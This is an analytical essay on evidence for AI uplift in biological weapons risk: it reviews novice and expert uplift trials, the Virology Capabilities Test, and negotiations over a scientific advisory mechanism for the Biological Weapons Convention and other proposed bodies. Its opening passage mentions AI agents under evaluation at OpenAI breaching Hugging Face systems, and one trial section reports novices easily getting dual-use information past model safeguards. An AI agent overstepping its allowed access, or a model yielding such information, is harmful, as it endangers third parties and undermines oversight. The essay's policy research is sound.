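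The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was not on the list either. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is near the limit of a civilian mandate. By late November the panel had also published a brief about building countries' capacity to use AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's page, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel does not appear to have announced a brief on biology by early December.

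So the panel is willing to depart from its plan in response to an incident. Biology has had no equivalent incident, and the panel would do better not to wait for one. A biology brief would mostly have to review experiments on people and AI models, which are difficult to summarise in a sentence that 40 panel members can accept.

### What the early trials found

Researchers in this field try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

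*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first of which were small. In the earliest, a 2023 classroom exercise, about three groups got relevant dual-use information from chatbots, but there was no controlled estimate of how much it helped them. In 2024, 15 teams played attackers, some using only the web and others also using a language model, and their results did not differ significantly. Anthropic also found no significant uplift that year in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

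These null results were weak, though a sceptic in 2024 could fairly say that the fear went beyond the evidence. If AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one between the 15 teams about 64% of the time. But with so few teams, a real effect could easily have been missed.

Newer models gave different results. Anthropic's later trial found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. The decision may well have been right, but it relied partly on an experiment Anthropic ran on its own product.

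### Models against virologists

Another way to assess a model is to compare its exam marks with those of specialists. The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but couldn't consult colleagues or AI.

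This is good evidence that the model has knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory to acquire, but poor evidence of what a novice could do with it. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language, and each question came with a list of statements to mark as true or false. A beginner whose experiment has failed has no such list and may not know which details to mention.

The test is also less useful for comparing newer models, because once a model beats nearly every expert, the score can't show how much better its successor is. The UN panel makes the same complaint about AI tests in general.

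### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested people rather than models alone, giving 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. They compared novices who could use several leading language models with those who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems and did all the work on a computer.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so participants were probably not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

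That last figure bears directly on the hazard boundary. Developers had drawn boundaries for these models, and most of the novices barely noticed them.

The sample of 57 people is weaker than it first appears. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which make up six of the eight sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and typically did one long task each. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack. These flaws probably don't explain all of such a large effect, but the multiple could be quite different for another group.

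### 153 novices in a laboratory

The most important study, and the hardest to interpret, is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. The trial, run by the US non-profit Active Site, is the largest and longest of its kind.

The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples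 didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

Other measures slightly favoured AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced that chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

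The headline result that AI didn't help warrants caution. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

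Participants with AI thought it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. If beginners learn laboratory work best by watching somebody else do it, then limits on what AI models may write leave a more useful source untouched.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, took a similar view of what matters. In their pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, they asked employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a basic genetic engineering task. They count uplift as real only when AI raises a beginner's practical skill to competence, so better answers on a screen are not enough.

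### Why the two large trials can both be right

The results from Zhang's and Hong's teams are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The panel's claim that AI is lowering the expertise threshold is therefore well supported for knowledge and problem-solving but unproven for laboratory work. The claim also covers deploying a biological agent, and none of these trials examined whether AI helps anyone do that.

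Neither trial reproduces a real attempt. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't need to find materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, all of which made the work easier. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help, and weren't allowed to study at home. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people involved, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

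Both trials also used models from 2025. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled two to four times between the end of the laboratory trial and December 2026. Progress on laboratory work may be much slower than progress on software. But a weak result for models from summer 2025 is not much reassurance about current ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

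The trials also provide little evidence about most of the world. The laboratory participants all lived near Boston and had to be proficient in English. The UN panel reports that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may be weaker in those languages. Researchers outside the West also study the subject. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory led *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which came out in the same month as the panel's report.

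### Experts predicted the wrong result

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% completion without AI and 27% with it.

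The forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do in general, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no such increase. A single underpowered trial doesn't prove that they were wrong about AI. It does show that specialists can misjudge how hard laboratory work is for other people, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it was for them as beginners.

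This is awkward for an assessment panel, which relies mainly on expert judgement. If the UN panel had polled biosecurity specialists in early 2025 and published their consensus, it would probably have told governments to expect a large effect in the laboratory. New experiments would have improved its answer more than polling additional experts, but the panel has no mandate to commission experiments.

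### What trials of novices leave out

Most of these trials study beginners, partly because they are easy to recruit and partly because many people fear that AI will greatly increase the number of possible attackers. People with some training might benefit more, since a beginner may follow a wrong answer for a week without noticing. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

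The evidence on experts is much thinner. The trial with 30 experts used Claude 3, a model from 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have since beaten the typical expert at some computer-based tasks, such as designing DNA fragments, but this doesn't measure how much AI helps experts. The GovAI publication recommends that researchers start piloting trials of how much AI helps experts now, because these trials will be much harder to design and run.

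A trial of beginners can use a fixed task that experts already know how to do. Testing whether AI helps experts create something new is harder, because researchers would need tasks with no known answer and enough scarce specialists to form two groups. They would also have to avoid creating something dangerous during the test. Companies have nevertheless written risk thresholds for this kind of help, and they are applying them with very little public evidence about experts.

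### Evidence about biological tools

Nearly all research on uplift has studied language models. The best-known evidence on biological AI models is an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index rates tools instead of testing people, and it is the source of the figures on openness that Chan and colleagues cite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential.

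That percentage is based on a small number of tools. The index looked closely at 57, so 23% is about 13 tools, and the 61.5% of that dangerous group that were fully open would be eight. Eight open tools could still matter a great deal, but reclassifying two or three would change the percentages noticeably.

An index is useful for deciding where to look first. It can cover many tools at little expense, without anyone handling dangerous material. But its ratings depend on what the assessors think a tool could contribute to an attack, and the laboratory trial showed that such judgements can be wrong. A tool that designs an impressive protein on a computer may be of little use to someone who can't make the protein or tell whether it works, but it might remove the hardest part of the project for a skilled team.

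Trials that combine language models with biological tools would help here, because Active Site's participants worked mainly with general chatbots. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, and wrong sequences were one of the things that held their participants back.

### Compared with what?

Even a perfect trial would not settle what to compare the AI with. Zhang and Hong's teams compared it with the internet, whereas the companies' thresholds use baselines from 2021 or 2023.

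The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial with a different comparison. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task, using either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, a rival. The trial was meant to estimate how much risk Beam's release would add to what was already available. Beam's developer states that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work, so it did not show whether any of the plans would have succeeded.

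The comparison is sound for a single release, because withholding one more model protects nobody if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer adopts this approach, each new model might pass the test by being only slightly more helpful than the last, while the total help available to a novice keeps growing. A fixed baseline such as 2021 would capture that growth, though it would also attribute to the newest model everything its predecessors had already made possible.

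The UN panel could help, without prescribing anything, by publishing a thematic brief that reports uplift separately for planning and for laboratory work, and for beginners and trained biologists. The brief could give the date of the models and the baseline beside each figure. Many entries would be blank, but a health ministry would at least learn that "poorly understood" means something different for a chatbot answering virology questions than for a trained team using a protein model.

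The brief would need regular updates, which depend on new trials. The GovAI author proposes a trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them well, more than the cost. The author also thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That advice is sensible because the laboratory study's results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last participant left the laboratory.

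## The missing scientific body of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention deals entirely with the weapons work that the UN panel has to leave alone. It bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, and in effect from using them. It had 188 members in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). A government could discuss AI-designed pathogens under the convention without first separating civilian cases from military ones, but it would have very little institutional scientific support.

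### A ban based on purpose

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may hold a biological agent or toxin only for a permitted purpose, such as making vaccines, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty uses this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned agents. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the rule covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The ban therefore already applies to a virus designed with an AI model if someone makes it as a weapon, without any amendment to the treaty.

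The criterion depends on intent, so it helps much less with the hazard boundary. A developer deciding whether to train on a virology paper doesn't know who will use the model or why. All three developers in the earlier example would pass the treaty's test, since none of them wants a weapon.

### Four staff and no inspectors

António Guterres told members of the Biological Weapons Convention in a video message on 7 December 2026 that the treaty has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

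The secretariat, called the Implementation Support Unit, has four people. Three of the posts date from 2006, and members agreed to the fourth only for 2023 to 2027. The unit runs meetings, keeps databases and collects the declarations members are supposed to submit to build confidence in one another. Many governments find it difficult to complete even these forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends letting them submit partial declarations until they can manage complete ones.

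The convention addresses new science mainly through Article XII, which requires reviews of the treaty to take scientific and technological developments into account. In practice, governments do this at a Review Conference every five years. That is a long interval for AI. OpenAI first released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the last conference was meeting.

Between conferences, governments can submit papers and listen to briefings. In August 2026, for example, the secretariat and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), held two discussions alongside the official negotiations, one of which covered RAND's risk ratings for AI-enabled biological tools. Such briefings can be excellent, but nobody has the job of assessing them and telling the members what the evidence shows overall.

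Members also meet once a year and could do some of this work then, but they haven't because Russia objects to the way observers might take part. Until members agree on observers, they can't adopt the rules of procedure they need to discuss substance. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes the annual meetings held since 2022 as doing little more than scheduling the next year's sessions.

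### How one state can stop a decision

The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current negotiations, defines consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with.

That veto did the most damage in 2001. Governments had spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty when the United States indicated that it could not agree to any outcome, and the talks stopped. Guthrie points out that without the consensus rule, the other governments could have continued, as several wanted to.

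Smaller failures have followed. In 2016 the Review Conference couldn't agree on a programme of work and left it to the next year's annual meeting, which agreed on one. In 2022, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, members could not complete their article-by-article review of the treaty because they disagreed over how to record recent allegations that some states were doing research related to biological weapons.

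There is a case for requiring consensus in a disarmament treaty. Governments are unlikely to accept inspections of their laboratories just because a majority of other governments voted for them, and a state that loses such a vote can leave the treaty. The case is weaker for scientific advice, because whether a language model helps a beginner grow cells does not depend on governments agreeing. At the February 2026 session, Meyer and some delegates accepted that scientific findings differ from political ones, but other delegates wanted the scientists to report by consensus.

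### What governments agreed in 2022

The same conference failed to finish its review but created a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to all members. It gave the group seven subjects, including scientific developments and verification, and 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. It asked the group to adopt a final report by consensus, preferably before the end of 2025.

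The conference went further on two subjects. It decided to develop, "with a view to establishing", a mechanism to review science and advise the members, and another to support international cooperation. This is weaker than deciding to create them. The working group must recommend how they should operate, and a Review Conference must approve the recommendations, again by consensus.

In the early sessions, negotiators mostly discussed concepts. They had a paper of possible elements by May 2025 and a full working text by August, though Meyer handled the two mechanisms separately, according to CBW Events. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that he borrowed from the advisory board of the chemical weapons treaty for the science mechanism. By October 2025 he had combined everything in one draft report.

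### An open body, a small committee, or both

A scientific body for the treaty could take either of two simple forms. Every member could send an expert. This would be fair to countries with few specialists, which would otherwise learn of the findings only after others had written them, but 188 people cannot easily draft a technical report. Alternatively, a small committee of chosen scientists could study questions in more depth and finish sooner, but most governments would have nobody on it.

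Members were already considering a hybrid of the two by early 2024, and it is the design in Meyer's draft. It has three parts.

| Part | Who belongs | Meetings | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member that wants to send one | Four days a year | A broad review of the chosen topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year, three days each | Findings and recommendations |
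| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed | Advice on one narrow question |

Under the October 2025 draft, members who wanted advice on AI protein design would first need a Review Conference to choose a broad theme, such as AI in the life sciences. An annual meeting could then pick protein design as a topic within that theme. The Review Group would discuss it for four days and pass its review to the Reporting Committee, which would write a report with recommendations for the next annual meeting. If neither body had the specialists needed, the chair could propose a temporary group.

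Some features of the draft compare well with those of the UN panel. The experts could make recommendations, which the panel may not do. Their reports would have to include minority views, so a health ministry could see, for example, that 20 members held one view and five another. The experts could also examine military work, and the draft lists defence organisations among the possible sources of committee members, along with universities and biological companies.

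AI companies don't appear in that list. The draft also prefers committee members who know how the treaty works, which would favour people who have attended its meetings for years over machine-learning engineers unfamiliar with it. AI specialists would more likely take part through the temporary groups.

The draft limits the mechanism to an advisory role and rules out any authority over policy, so the experts could recommend a hazard boundary for AI models but could not adopt one. Participants in the UNIDIR discussions agreed that the mechanism should remain advisory.

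### The same argument inside the hybrid

Choosing a hybrid design has not settled how much control governments should have over the scientists. Delegations are now negotiating that question in individual clauses, where their positions are easier to see than in the choice between overall designs. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft, while Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has also objected to several passages.

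The American objections to the science mechanism concern its membership. Many delegations want the text to call for fair representation of regions and of men and women. The United States has tried to delete that language, and in August 2026 it was the only delegation that would not join a compromise on it.

The experts' independence has been harder to settle. Everyone accepts that they should serve as individuals. But if an expert resigns and the government that nominated them chooses the successor, the seat starts to look as if it belongs to that government. Many delegations preferred to let the mechanism's chair choose. Under the version they agreed in August, the members meet informally to decide. Delegates also asked what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, and found no answer. Guthrie, who has filled in conflict-of-interest declarations himself, thinks the damage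 to a scientist's reputation is a fair deterrent.

Delegations disagreed over who should create temporary groups, the part of the design best suited to a fast-moving subject like AI. Some wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to set them up. Others warned that this would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. The draft proposes a silence procedure, under which a group goes ahead unless a member objects in writing. This is quick when no one objects, but it lets any single member block a group.

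The renewal clause may be the most important. Under the October draft, the mechanism's mandate would end unless the next Review Conference renewed it. Some delegates would rather have it continue until a conference decides to close it. The two rules would have much the same effect with majority voting. With consensus, however, the draft's rule would let any one state end the mechanism by refusing to renew it, while the alternative would let any one state keep it going by refusing to close it.

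### The rehearsal in Trieste

Scientists have tried out the hybrid design once, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised the exercise with the US National Academies. Its two stages matched the two main parts of the design. In November 2023 a larger group met online in the role of the open body to narrow down the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024 a smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, in the role of the committee.

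The second meeting brought together 38 participants from 32 countries, representing all five UN regional groups, and another 20 people observed online. InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) lists a chair from the partnership and vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. One of the rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and the person acting as science adviser came from an American national laboratory, although diplomats from the two countries have had trouble agreeing on much in the actual negotiations.

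The participants first heard three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg discussed how AI might affect the treaty, including efforts to check compliance and trace the source of an attack. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described how South Africans use AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered what language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories could and could not do.

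After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, and both groups answered the same four questions: how AI could help or harm international cooperation in biology, and how it could help or harm security. They then reconvened to compare answers and go through a draft report.

They judged language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the treaty. Their most pressing concern was protein design, because tools that design protein drugs might also design toxins or prions, the misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as CJD. They suggested assigning that subject to a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists. They also wanted a plain introduction to AI for the treaty's members, and for AI to be a standing item on the agenda of any future mechanism.

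On several points they were more cautious than much of the public discussion at the time. They noted that AI produces designs, and that turning a design into a weapon still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some worried that talk of AI would draw attention away from familiar pathogens, which might be easier for an attacker to get and use. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits the point about skilled people well.

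Other judgements were soon out of date. The participants said protein design tools could not scale up to something as complex as a virus. Scientists have since used the Evo models to write working virus genomes, and Meyer cited reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature when he opened the August 2026 session. The Trieste group did expect some of the limits it listed to weaken, which is largely why it wanted continuous review.

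The two groups also produced findings that seemed to contradict each other, that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by spreading information and that it could widen the gap because using AI well takes money and expertise. According to the report, the discussion that led to the hopeful answer hadn't considered the cost of running the tools. An open body with experts from poorer countries ought to be good at catching that kind of omission, as happened in this exercise.

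### What two days in Italy could not test

The rehearsal shows that scientists from rival countries can discuss AI and biology and agree on an account of what they said. In two days they discussed far more aspects of biological misuse than the UN panel's report covered in its four sentences on the subject. But the organisers had removed most of what makes the real negotiations hard.

The organizers chose and invited the participants. In the actual mechanism, governments would nominate people, and some would nominate officials who know their ministry's position better than the relevant science. The participants also met under the Chatham House Rule, so nobody outside would learn who had said what, and an expert who departed from their government's line ran little risk at home.

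They also did not attempt formal recommendations, so the exercise stopped just short of the difficult part of setting the hazard boundary. A list of possible benefits and harms is easy to endorse when nothing follows from it, and this one seldom indicates how likely each item is. A recommendation to keep certain viral sequences out of training data would have been a much better test of agreement, because experts from countries that build the models, countries that only use them, and countries that suspect such limits are disguised export restrictions might have reacted quite differently.

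No one had to receive the advice, either. The partnership credits much of the success to its own and the US National Academies' networks, which served as neutral conveners. The real mechanism would instead rely on the treaty's tiny secretariat and report to governments that might disagree over whether to discuss its findings at all. Most of those governments' representatives would be new to the process. Guthrie noticed that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the diplomats in the room had attended the briefings on scientific advice that outside groups ran before the 2022 conference. The other diplomats who attended had moved to new postings.

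### Tied to a fund and to verification

Very few delegations object to scientific advice itself. The mechanism is stalled partly because it belongs to a package whose other elements are much more divisive.

The proposed scientific mechanism is paired with one for cooperation. Article X of the treaty obliges members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology as fully as possible. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that without a protocol or supporting institution, each member decides for itself what this requires. The 2022 conference promised both mechanisms in consecutive paragraphs, and some delegates think they must have equal prominence. Negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms follow the same structure.

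The cooperation mechanism would have a steering group of 20 members and a fund to pay for projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. India has pointed out that all members were originally meant to pay into the fund, and that contributions were made voluntary for the sake of consensus. The United States opposed taking money from anyone other than member states, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned in August 2026 that it probably wouldn't contribute if the European Union could not.

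An older dispute about export controls underlies the fund. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help somebody make a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out this dispute as deeply contested even after the progress of the August session. The dispute also matters for AI, because many governments would see a rule limiting who may use a powerful biological model as another export control.

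Verification is the third strand. Members broadly agree to start another working group on it, which would report to the Review Conference after next, in 2032, but they disagree about what it may consider. The United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others want it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to cooperate. Members also dispute whether every measure must be legally binding. Donald Trump promised American leadership on enforcing the treaty in his speech to the UN in September 2025 (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*), but that has not made the details any easier to settle.

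A government that cares mostly about vaccines has little reason to spend political effort on a science committee unless the package also includes something it wants. This trade probably explains why the 2022 conference agreed to anything, but it also means that a dispute over export licences can hold up a panel of biologists.

### December 2025 to December 2026

The working group was supposed to finish in December 2025, the treaty's fiftieth anniversary year, but it did not get through its 29-page draft. After three days delegates had nearly reached the bottom of page 9, according to CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025). When the session closed two days later, they were at the top of page 21 and the draft had grown to 33 pages. Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier meetings. Members had agreed on about half the text, and they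 scheduled an extra week for February.

The share of the draft that was agreed or provisionally agreed rose from about 75% at the end of the February 2026 session to 93.5% at the end of August. These figures somewhat overstate the progress, because agreement on a paragraph binds nobody until delegations agree on the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The remaining text was also the hardest to settle. Meyer had postponed discussion of the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, which would largely decide whether the science mechanism could act without waiting five years for permission.

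Staff funding was also unsettled. The October 2025 draft would have expanded the secretariat from four people to seven, but in February delegates agreed on the paragraph about its expansion with the numbers left blank.

The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. Guterres told the delegates that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged them to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

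An agreed report would still have to go to the Review Conference in 2027, where any member could block it. If the conference approved the mechanism, governments would have to nominate experts, who would then have to hold their first round of meetings. A first report from the experts before 2028 looks unlikely. Meyer has suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, so that they aren't delayed until 2032.

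Failure to reach an agreement would be worse than a delay. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding", and that they would be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might do better, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no article on cooperation, so a scientific body attached to it would not need to be paired with a body for cooperation.

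## Proposals for a new body on AI and biology

Since 2020, five proposals dealing with biological weapons, AI, or both have emerged as alternatives to the treaty's advisory mechanism. Two of them, from a US non-profit and a group of research institutes, would mainly bring experts together to give advice. Kazakhstan has proposed a permanent agency. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a new prohibition backed by common tests, and US President Donald Trump has offered a way to police the existing prohibition.

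Very little of this would produce a hazard boundary, and the part that might is not the part that made the headlines.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI has already started a body devoted solely to AI and biology, the AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" is the field's shorthand for the overlap). NTI's 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, sets out the forum's goals of reaching a shared view of the risks and benefits, guiding research on reducing the risks, and spreading tools and good practice.

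NTI wanted AI developers, life scientists, biosecurity experts and government officials from both rich and poor countries to take part. It complained that a few mostly Western countries, companies and organisations were doing the work on safeguards. One participant argued for including other countries on the grounds that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI, "but the risks will come for free".

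The forum works through temporary groups, and NTI suggested two to begin with. One would compare accounts of how an attacker might use AI and share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. The other would develop safeguards for biological design tools. The forum has no power over anyone, so a developer that disliked the results could ignore them.

NTI took the first steps itself and hoped the forum would become independent, with its own staff, within two to three years, by 2027 at the latest. Funding could come from philanthropies or governments. NTI wrote that the forum's leaders should protect it from undue influence by any one donor, but didn't explain how.

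So far the forum's main public product is the July 2025 statement on biosecurity risks. NTI lists 43 signatories, who signed as individuals. They include Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel; a former prime minister of New Zealand; and scientists from Tsinghua University, Tianjin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nigeria's biotechnology agency. Only one, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, came from a leading developer of general language models. The signatories agreed that there is a problem but were vaguer about what to do, calling for everyone to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches".

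NTI has since published two "horizon scans" of new AI tools for biology, the first in March 2026. The second reports steady, incremental progress since the first. The scans resemble the work of an assessment panel, except that no group of governments has to receive or respond to them.

NTI wants the forum to lead to a larger, global platform for sharing norms, tools and standards. Its *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls the forum "a great starting point." NTI supports the argument with an exercise it ran at the Munich Security Conference, in which a fictional extremist group used AI to engineer a virus that killed more than 60 million people. Exercises like this are good at getting officials' attention, but the scriptwriters chose the death toll, so it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

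### Why NTI looked at aviation

Before deciding what form the forum should take, NTI compared seven existing organisations. Most of them brought good people together but fell short because they did not write standards.

The exception was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency with real authority to set technical standards for air travel in 193 countries. ICAO's full membership meets in an assembly. Between assemblies, a smaller elected council that includes the states of "chief importance" in air transport makes the decisions. Independent experts do the technical work on subjects the council picks, while industry and governments observe. NTI thought this structure might give every country a place and the countries that build AI a larger role.

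NTI objected to the ICAO model because a standard takes two years on average, which is probably too long for AI. It also noted that the aviation industry is well defined, while it is unclear who should represent AI.

Aviation also differs from AI in a way NTI doesn't discuss. Airlines have a strong reason to follow common standards because their planes have to land in other countries, whose governments can turn away planes they consider unsafe. Developers can distribute model weights without going through a similar check, so an ICAO for biological AI models would need another way to get them to follow its standards, perhaps through the companies that sell computing power or synthetic DNA.

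NTI left open whether the forum would, in the long term, become part of a UN agency or another standard-setting body, stay independent, or join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies but no governments. NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI. Its fallback was a "coalition of the willing", in which a few governments start and others join later.

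For the short term, NTI recommended copying the World Economic Forum, which is good at convening business and political leaders, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS is an independent foundation based in Switzerland that NTI helped set up, so NTI has some stake in the recommendation. IBBIS brings together technical experts to build tools and strengthen standards, beginning with the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

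That work comes closer to setting a hazard boundary than anything the forum has done, because a company screening an order has to decide which sequences are dangerous, and a common tool encourages companies to make the same decision. But a DNA supplier can ask a customer who they are and refuse to ship, while someone filtering training data has to decide about a sequence once, for every future user. NTI itself worried that IBBIS's reach might be limited without official ties to the UN or a similar body.

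### Twenty recommendations with Chinese and Russian support

In December 2025, an unusual mix of 14 organisations endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The 14 include INHR itself, which is registered in the US and has an arm in Geneva, as well as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India, and IBBIS.

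The text came out of a dialogue on military AI among American, Chinese and other experts, which INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology. The group met online and in Thailand and the United States, then during 2025 alongside larger meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. Members spoke for themselves, not their governments. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money away, funded INHR's part in the dialogue. CNAS staff helped draft the text, but as a rule CNAS doesn't endorse documents.

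Sixteen of the 20 recommendations cover what governments should do at home. They apply to general language models and biological AI models, and focus on harms that could spread worldwide. INHR wants governments to make safety tests routine, build their own ability to probe models for weaknesses, and require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It warns testers not to confirm a suspected danger by creating it in a laboratory. It also asks governments to consider whether to limit access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

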